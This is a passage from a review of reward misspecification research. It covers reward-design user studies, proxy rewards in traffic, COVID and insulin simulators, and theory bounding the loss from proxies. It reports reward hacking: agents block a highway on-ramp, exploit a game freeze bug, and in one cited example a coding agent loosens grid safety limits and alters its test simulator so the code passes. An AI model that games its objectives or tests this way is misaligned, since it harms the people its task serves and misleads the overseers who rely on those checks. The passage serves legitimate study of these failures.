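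Another participant, P23, knew about the problem and still wrote a reward function that had it. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gives 0.5 for that state. Booth and colleagues found it valid with food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite corners, and the same rough sums give this result. If the food is three steps away, a successful trip earns 11.35 and drinking for the same 17 steps earns 8.5. If it is nine steps away, the trip earns 14.05 and drinking earns 14.5. The best policy changes somewhere between three steps and nine, which a designer could hardly see by inspection.

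### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A valid reward function can also work badly with most algorithms. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it performs better than some alternative in the settings where the designer tested it but worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings.

They first looked for this without any participants. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded the combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, leaving 5,196 reward functions. For each, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of every action in every state, and counted the steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the reward functions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are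 the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at the first setting has about a 53.5% chance of beating it at the second, compared with 50% if the two settings were unrelated. Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks, on 107 of the rewards participants had written. Five of the six correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

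These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The discount factor is part of the goal's definition, and at 0.5 a meal nine steps away counts for 0.2% of a meal now, so some rewards should change rank when the discount factor changes. The scores are also noisy. One reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], gave an average of 232,055 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, they put the DDQN average between 94,790 and 182,944. Such noise pulls rank correlations towards zero. But the gap between the two algorithms persisted, as did every other extreme case they re-ran, so the effect is real even if its size is uncertain.

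Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to train agents on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if one of that person's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. One of them, P20, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept them fed for 1,031.

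The difference was not that large in all 15 cases. A reward counted as "clearly better" if it led to 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four more per 200-step episode. The test shows that most of these participants had abandoned a reward that worked better with some standard algorithm than their final one did. Because the test did not include the algorithm each participant had submitted, it does not establish that the final reward was better even with that algorithm.

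### An exact reward that was easy to write

The exact reward in Hungry Thirsty is easy to write. It is four digits long and follows directly from the instructions, which told participants to get the agent to eat as much as possible. Participants spent most of an hour on the approximate rewards, which were usually worse. The argument that designers settle for a proxy because they cannot write down what they want therefore does not apply here.

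The exact reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], was also a good one to learn from. Among the 107 rewards that Booth and colleagues tested with four algorithms, it was the best for two of the algorithms. In the larger Q-learning experiment with a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the exact reward multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, and in a task of fixed length neither change affects which policy is best.

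The study does support the other half of the argument, that proxies limit an agent in ways their designers fail to foresee. These designers had four numbers to set in a world of 16 or 36 squares, and they could watch the result. Across the two grids, more than half of them still wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Someone weighing dozens of terms for a car on a public road will probably predict the best policy less well.

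That extrapolation warrants caution. An engineer working on a real product has more than an hour to design a reward and more than $10 at stake. The format may also have encouraged the error, since a person who sees four blanks, one for each condition, is likely to start grading the conditions. Booth and colleagues point out that they studied only one task, and that it had a known true measure, which many real tasks lack.

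They advise writing the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second version freely while judging the agent by the first. They also see the invalid rewards as support for inverse reward design.

### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Separating the two rewards makes sense only because an agent can sometimes do better on a reward that differs from the true one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) demonstrated this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the source of the original version of Hungry Thirsty. They searched 3,240 reward functions for the one that kept a Q-learning agent fed for the most steps over a life of 75,000. The best reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. Those of the form [0, 0, x, x], which include the exact one, did very poorly.

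This need not contradict the later result, because the agents in the 2009 experiment lived on the larger grid and had less than a fifth of the experience that Booth and colleagues gave theirs. With so little time, faster learning matters a great deal. Part of the gain came from giving hunger a slightly negative reward. If the agent's estimates start near zero, every action it has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores.

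The rest came from discouraging thirst. The winning reward makes a hungry agent lose 0.04 per step for also being thirsty. Singh and colleagues found that performance peaked at that value, and that penalizing thirst too heavily kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating. P25 set the same penalty at 1.3. The participants were right that some shaping could help, but each had about four attempts to find a value in a narrow range.

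A sharper example appears in a follow-up from 2010. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it plans as though its current observation told it everything, so it cannot keep track of which corridors it has already checked. They compared three rewards over 10,000 steps:

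| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise (the true reward) | 1.1 |
| None, so that the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| A little for eating, much more for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

With the true reward, the bird gets stuck because its faulty model predicts food where it found food before. A bonus for doing something it has not done lately makes it move from corridor to corridor, which is the right behavior in this world. Potential-based shaping would not have been enough, because it preserves the best policy, and the best policy this bird could compute for the true reward was the one that got it stuck.

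Singh and colleagues define an agent's optimal reward as the candidate reward that leads it to the highest expected true score over the environments it may face, given how it learns. If the true reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward does at least as well as the true one, and for a limited agent it can do much better.

How much the novelty bonus helps depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan moved at random under any reward. At intermediate depths the novelty bonus helped greatly, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. From a depth of eight, the bird could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, so no other reward could beat the true one.

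These results are an exception to the idea that a proxy holds an agent back, but they offer designers little reassurance. In every case the researchers used the true measure to choose among the candidates, so finding the better reward still required knowing what they wanted. That reward was also tuned to the agent's weaknesses. If the designer later gives the agent more planning depth or experience, the reason for departing from the true reward disappears, but any error in the reward remains.

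### Checking a reward against whole trajectories

Most of the mistakes in Hungry Thirsty came from comparing conditions when the designer should have been comparing trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned that comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks some trajectories. The designer computes the return of each one under the proposed reward and counts how often the two rankings agree:

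coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs whose order under the reward matches the person's ranking, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. This is the rank correlation from the overfitting experiments, applied here to trajectories.

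In the paper's car example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a trip that ends in a crash one time in ten, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky trip above staying parked, while most people would prefer the reverse. The four options form six pairs, and only this pair is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

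The calculation needs no true reward and no training, so it takes much less work than building an agent to see how it behaves. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that neither rescaling a reward nor adding a potential-based bonus changes the coefficient, provided the trajectories in each pair start in the same way. P25 would have seen the reversed order at once by comparing a successful trip to the food with steady drinking.

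Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient, again with Hungry Thirsty. Each saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. With only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time, and with an additional plot of the two rankings, 95%. They also rated the work less demanding with this help, at about 2 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

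This task was easier than the one Booth and colleagues set, because the participants chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own. The ranking also had no mistakes, since the experimenters generated it from the true measure. A human expert would take time to produce such a ranking and might get some of it wrong.

A later experiment came closer to real design. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. An expert had judged pairs of video clips, and every participant could see which clip in each pair their weights scored higher. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, though the size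 of the difference is very uncertain with groups this small. The work remained slow, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

The coefficient can only detect faults in trajectories that somebody has ranked, so a reward may score 1 even though its best policy behaves in a way nobody anticipated. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but larger tasks seem to need more. Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to filter rewards for their racing game. It predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once they had collected enough comparisons, and the few dozen from their main experiments were probably too few for the filter to help much.

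## Traffic, lockdown and insulin control: true performance under a proxy

Booth and colleagues studied the rewards people wrote for a tiny task. In a 2022 experiment, Pan and colleagues wrote plausible proxies for larger simulated tasks, trained weaker and stronger agents on each one, and measured how the agents did on both the proxy and the true reward.

The researchers could measure the true reward because they had a formula for it in every task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how hard an exact reward is to write, but it can show how much true reward an agent loses by optimizing a proxy.

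### The four tasks

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sees the position and speed of its own cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets its cars' acceleration. In one version, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. In another, the highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle driving.

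In the COVID task, the agent sets one of five levels of restrictions for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day it can move up or down one level or stay. It receives test results but not the real number of infections. The true reward balances public health, the economy and the political damage from restrictions.

The insulin task simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor. Every five minutes the agent uses the last four hours of readings and doses to decide how much insulin to give. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

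### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies and sorted them by type of flaw. A misweighted proxy contains the right attributes in the wrong proportions. For example, the true reward might penalise both commute time and acceleration, which burns fuel, while the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly.

In an ontological error, the proxy uses different attributes from the true reward to capture the same concept. A designer who wants to reduce congestion could measure it by commute time or by car speed, which are not the same. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. A city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only the highways, and end up pushing congestion onto local streets.

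The table lists the nine proxies. The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks got larger and whether it fell suddenly.

| Task | Proxy | Error | Fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
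| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The categories overlap a little. Ignoring political cost amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so it could also count as a misweighting.

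### How average speed rewards a blocked road

Replacing commute time with average speed looks harmless, since faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. Some made-up figures show what goes wrong at the on-ramp. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and one waiting to merge. If it merges, everyone has to slow down a little, and all eleven cars travel at 25 metres per second. If the agent stops it on the ramp, the other ten can travel at 30, and the average speed is

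(10 × 30 + 0) / 11 ≈ 27.3.

Blocking the ramp therefore scores higher on the proxy, although merging gives a shorter average commute. If each car has 600 metres to go, merging gets all eleven there in 24 seconds. With the ramp blocked, ten cars take 20 seconds and the eleventh never arrives. Even if its commute is counted as only 300 seconds, the average is (10 × 20 + 300) / 11 ≈ 45.5 seconds, almost twice as long.

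The two measures differ because a car's speed can't go below zero, while its delay can grow without limit. Blocking the ramp takes at most one car's speed out of the average, however long the passengers wait. With five cars on the highway, blocking gives an average of 5 × 30 / 6 = 25, the same as merging, and with fewer it scores worse, so a designer who tried this proxy on a quiet road would see nothing wrong with it.

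In the simulations, smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

### What happened as the agents got stronger

A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training sets. Pan and colleagues varied it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. With four of those five, true reward dropped sharply at a certain size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

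The COVID agent that ignored political cost went through one of these. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which helped health and the economy. But it meant imposing strict rules when the public could see little sign of an outbreak, which might cause unrest. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much weight political cost deserves, and some public health officials would probably prefer the larger networks' policy.

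One likely reason the drops are sudden, though the experiment doesn't establish it, is that behaviour between the old strategy and the new one scores no better than the old. A car that creeps onto the highway holds up everyone behind it, so it may well score worse than both a car that merges briskly and one that never moves. The agent would then have to switch strategies completely to raise its score.

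Results from smaller networks don't predict these sudden drops, so Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a policy people have already checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on the task where the highway narrows and 45% on the COVID task. Another scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on the traffic proxy that monitors speed only near the merge. All three scored below 60% on at least one proxy.

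Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also tried other ways of making the agents more capable, testing each in one task. In Riverraid they trained for longer on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In the traffic task they let the agent control acceleration more precisely, and in the COVID task they gave the agent more test results. Both changes lowered the true reward, though only slightly for COVID.

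In the traffic and COVID results, stronger agents earned about the same proxy reward as weaker ones but less true reward, so they weren't quite trading one for the other. This can happen whenever a proxy gives equal scores to policies that the designer would rank differently, because training on the proxy then doesn't favor the better policy.

### Why a correlated proxy can still fail

The proxies may have been harmful because they had little to do with the true rewards. Pan and colleagues checked this with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like the rank correlation but compares values instead of their order. For each network size, they took one version of the agent from the first 1% of training and the version with the highest proxy reward, and ran each 30 times.

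Most correlations were strongly positive, including for some of the proxies that did harm, though the paper plots the correlations without listing their values. They were lower after training but still high. Only one tested pair, average speed and commute time at the on-ramp, had a negative correlation, and it also showed the most reward hacking. Pairs with very high correlations showed none. So a weak or negative correlation is a useful warning sign, but a strongly positive one does not make a proxy safe.

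The on-ramp figures show how a single day can weaken a strong correlation. On three hypothetical days, one busy, one average and one quiet, all eleven cars merge normally and travel at 20, 25 and 30 metres per second respectively, so their 600-metre trips take 30, 24 and 20 seconds. The correlation between average speed and the true reward (negative commute time) is 0.99. Adding a day with a blocked ramp, an average speed of 27.3 metres per second and an average commute of 45.5 seconds lowers the correlation to 0.10. A designer who saw only the first three days would have no way to know this, and training favours days like the fourth.

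*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. Average speed correlates positively with the true reward under human-like driving, but Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for their own agents, because the correlation depends on the driving policy as well as on the two reward functions.

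Pan and colleagues' way of measuring correlation can also make a bad policy look good. They compared runs of the same policy, which shows whether runs with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true reward. A policy that always locks down too early will still do better on both when the virus happens to spread slowly, so its correlation can be high even if its average true reward is very low.

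### The proxies that did no harm

As networks grew, true reward fell under only one of the four misweighted proxies, the one for lane changes, but under four of the five others. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a proxy that gives an attribute too little weight still penalizes damage to it, while a proxy that omits the attribute doesn't. In the COVID proxies, for example, giving health too little weight didn't lower true reward, but leaving out political cost did.

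The remaining harmless proxy is more surprising because it rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score, which players usually raise by shooting. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. A proxy that seems wrong can work if the same skill increases both rewards. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they could survive without shooting or moving forward.

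"Harmless" here means that larger networks did no worse. The Riverraid proxy for smooth movement counts as harmless, yet longer training on it lowered the true reward. To test the detectors, one author labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Of the 10 policies labelled for the misweighted on-ramp traffic task, 7 were problematic. These labels only compare policies with one another, so they don't show that the proxy made anything worse, but they make it harder to call the proxy safe.

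The harmful proxies often produced decent agents. Of the labelled policies, 7 of the 23 trained on average speed and 6 of the 13 trained without political cost were problematic. The policy that Pan and colleagues chose as trustworthy for the average-speed task had a single layer of four units. A designer who worked only with agents that small could have used average speed for years without noticing a problem.

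Five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice, because Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to study misspecification, and another set of nine could have given a very different count.

### Which insulin reward was the true one?

The insulin result is the hardest to interpret, because accounts disagree about which reward was the proxy. In the main text of the 2022 paper, the proxy measures health risk, in particular the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, to a patient who struggles to afford it. Larger networks lowered the health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall.

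Pan and colleagues based the costs on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Preventing one visit therefore pays for about 4,200 units. A plan that uses ten extra units a day has to prevent at least one visit about every 14 months to save the patient money.

The paper's summary table makes this less clear by giving the objective as minimising health risk, and the appendix has no reward formulas that would settle the question. Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later reversed the roles, treating health as the true goal and cost as the proxy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses two alternative true rewards for the same simulator, one that puts health risk first and one that combines the cost of treatment with the risk of death.

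According to the main text, the larger networks in 2022 made the patient safer but cost the patient more money. A doctor might call that a success, in which case four of the nine proxies would count as harmful. The reversed version is a much clearer failure, because the agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health.

### Later tests of the same tasks

Researchers still use these simulators to study reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, uses the highway merge and pandemic simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues give the most direct measure of how much true reward an agent loses by training on the proxies. They compared a reference policy with policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward. The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mix of real and hand-written pandemic strategies,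 and a conventional insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, training on the true reward improved on the reference policy by 1.35, while training on the proxy did worse than the reference policy by 55.1, about 41 times as much. The loss from training on the proxy was 18 times the possible gain in the insulin task, with health as the true goal, and 1.8 times in the COVID task. In all three tasks, keeping the reference policy would have been better than training on the proxy.

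These figures show how bad the damage can get, but not how likely it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings that ensured reward hacking. They also used only one network size per task, so they didn't test whether the true reward drops suddenly as agents get larger.

Leaving the same attribute out of the reward can also lead to different behavior in different experiments, so a designer who knows what is missing still cannot predict exactly what the agent will do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a COVID agent, trained without political cost, that keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. The larger networks in 2022 were also trained without political cost, but they acted early and kept the average level of restrictions down.

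Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their explanation that correlated proxies fail when an agent leaves familiar situations. They trained new policies on the same proxies, but penalised combinations of situation and action that were rare under the reference policy. The true reward rose to −1,150 for traffic, −11.17 for COVID and −47,600 for insulin, better than the reference policy's in every case. For traffic and insulin, this closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward.

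Penalising only unusual actions also prevented most of the damage, but the agent clearly outperformed the reference policy only in the traffic task and did about as well as it in the COVID and insulin tasks. An agent can give slightly too little insulin at each step without any action looking unusual, yet the patient's glucose can still drift far outside the healthy range. The penalty also had to be the right size. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several sizes and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who has only the proxy could not do.

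## How far an approximate reward limits an agent: the theory

The simulator experiments measured how much agents lost by optimizing a proxy in a few tasks. Theorists have looked for limits on this loss that hold in every task that meets certain conditions. Their results range from a guarantee that the loss is small to a finding that it can be unlimited, depending mostly on where the proxy may be wrong.

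### When the proxy is nearly right at every step

Suppose a task lasts H steps, and at every step the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε (epsilon), whatever the agent does. For any policy, the expected return under the proxy, Ĵ, is then within εH of the expected return under the true reward, J. Let π̂ be the best policy for the proxy and π* the best policy for the true reward. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − εH

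Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*)

Ĵ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − εH

The first and third lines hold because the proxy is accurate to within ε at each step, and the second holds because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Together they give J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − 2εH, so the agent loses at most 2εH by training on the proxy. With discounting and no fixed end, the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), and the largest possible loss is 2ε/(1 − γ).

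If ε is 0.01 and the task lasts 1,000 steps, the agent can lose up to 20. A discount factor of 0.999 gives the same figure. Whether 20 is a lot depends on the scale of the true reward. For an agent that could earn 1 at every step, it is 2% of the total. If the true reward is a single 1 for success at the end, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless. For a half-hour drive with 18,000 decisions, ε would have to be below about 0.000028 to keep the loss under 1.

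The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one policy earns a true reward of 0.52 per step and another earns 0.50, and the proxy gives both 0.51. The proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01, but an agent trained on it has no reason to choose the better policy. Over 1,000 steps, the worse one earns 20 less.

These results require the proxy to be accurate wherever π̂ and π* lead. A designer knows neither policy in advance and usually checks the proxy on behaviour they have already seen. Suppose familiar behaviour earns a true reward of 0.5 per step, and the proxy is exactly right except in one state, where it gives 1 and the true reward is 0. If familiar behaviour reaches that state once in 10,000 steps, the average error is 0.0001. Using this average in the formula would give a loss of at most 0.2 over 1,000 steps. But an agent that maximises the proxy will stay in that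 state if it can. Its proxy return is then 1,000 and its true return is 0, so it loses at least the 500 that familiar behaviour would have earned. The traffic agent that blocked the on-ramp had found a similar situation.

### Rewards that leave attributes out

A proxy that omits an attribute can't stay within a small ε of the true reward, because its error grows with the damage to that attribute. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm this can cause. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

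For example, suppose two attributes, a and b, share 100 units of a resource, so a + b = 100. The person's utility is √a + √b, but the proxy is only a. The robot starts at a = 20 and moves units from b to a.

| a (the proxy) | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

At first the robot helps, because the person has little of a and plenty of b. Past a = 50, each further unit of a makes the person worse off, and past a = 80 the person would have been better off without the robot. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so the turning point can't be detected from it.

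Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes settle down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. This is because, as long as such an attribute is above its minimum, the robot can raise the proxy by reducing it a little further. This alone need not be a disaster, and in the example the person still has a utility of 10.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the robot eventually pushes the person below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem requires, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. This is true, for instance, if the attributes contribute to utility separately and each brings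 less and less benefit, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows.

Both conditions matter. If something prevented the robot from taking b below 30, it would stop at a = 70 with a utility of 13.8, and the person would still have gained. If utility were 2a + b, every unit moved from b to a would add 1, so leaving b out would do no harm. A designer can therefore safely omit an attribute if it can't fall far, or if the listed attributes stay more valuable than it however much of them there is, but neither is true of safety in driving.

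The paper's example is a recommender system that should balance advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy included only two of these four goals, utility rose at first but ended below its starting point, whichever two the designers chose.

One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example with a and b, however, a robot that had to keep b at 80 could do nothing, because all 100 units are already in use. The robot would also have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

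The designer can also keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer checks the state of the world and sets the proxy to reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At a = 20, one more unit of a adds about 0.11 to utility and one more unit of b adds about 0.06, so the designer chooses a. At a = 50 the two are equal, and the designer switches the robot off. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and acts slowly relative to how often the designer checks. If the robot might destroy any amount of b for a tiny gain in a, the designer's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

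Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check, the person puts two attributes in the proxy: the one that matters most then and the one that matters least. The robot trades one for the other while holding everything else fixed. The person never has to write the complete formula, but they must compare all the attributes again at every check, so the method does not help with an attribute nobody has thought of.

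### How much information a safe reward must carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much a designer has to tell an agent to make it safe. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, the environment produces an outcome, and the true reward gives that outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome can be as detailed as a full record of everything that happens. They call the objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. A designer can therefore reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

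The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how the environment works. The agent then learns the environment thoroughly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has no information about the world or what people want, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to anyone. The researchers set a safety threshold between the values of these two results and call anything below it catastrophic, so only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

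Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the system shuts down to protect itself. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but the researchers argue there are too many possible failures to find and forbid in advance.

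Their theorem puts a minimum on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy contains, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The minimum is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline term, q, is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The attainability, p, is the chance that an agent could produce a particular outcome if it knew its environment and tried to, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

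With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the part in brackets is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If attainability is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only increases it to 5.5 million.

The factor of 1/p is needed because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to give the agent a list of them to go down until it finds one it can achieve. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the agent will have to try about a million on average.

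Marklund and colleagues make this precise in a simplified case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will produce whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in about half of the groups to reach a threshold of 0.5. If only 1% of outcomes are safe, a proxy that contains no information about safety would give a safe outcome in 1% of the groups. Going from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group, and because the groups are independent, the designer needs at least 2.33 million bits in total.

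### How rare are safe outcomes?

The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, roughly a short novel in plain text. If the designer answers yes-or-no questions about which of two outcomes is better, each answer carries at most one bit, so they would need to give at least 2.3 million answers. That would be expensive but possible for a large company. However, 2.3 million bits is only a minimum, and a proxy that contains that much information could still be unsafe.

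Marklund and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion for their coding agent, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Specifying a plan with millions or billions of outcomes would then take millions or billions of terabytes, more than any designer could supply.

The number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a record is needed to describe one. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough to find a safe one, however long the records were. The table shows how the minimum number of bits grows as safe outcomes become rarer in the simplified case, with a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million.

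| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.29 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 499 | 62 megabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 4 trillion | 500,000 terabytes |

In the third row, a safe outcome is as unlikely as a thousand fair coin flips all landing heads, yet a designer could still store the information on a cheap memory stick. The last row assumes a one-terabyte record in which almost every bit has to be right. Real logs contain many details that nobody cares about, such as the exact millisecond of a test, so the true figure is probably far less extreme.

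The paper supports the assumption that safe outcomes are rare by describing a powerful agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which would leave a world unlike anything people know. This is a reasonable argument that most conceivable outcomes are bad, but it doesn't establish how rare the good ones are. The conclusion depends on the difference between the table's third and fourth rows.

### Can the agent generalise?

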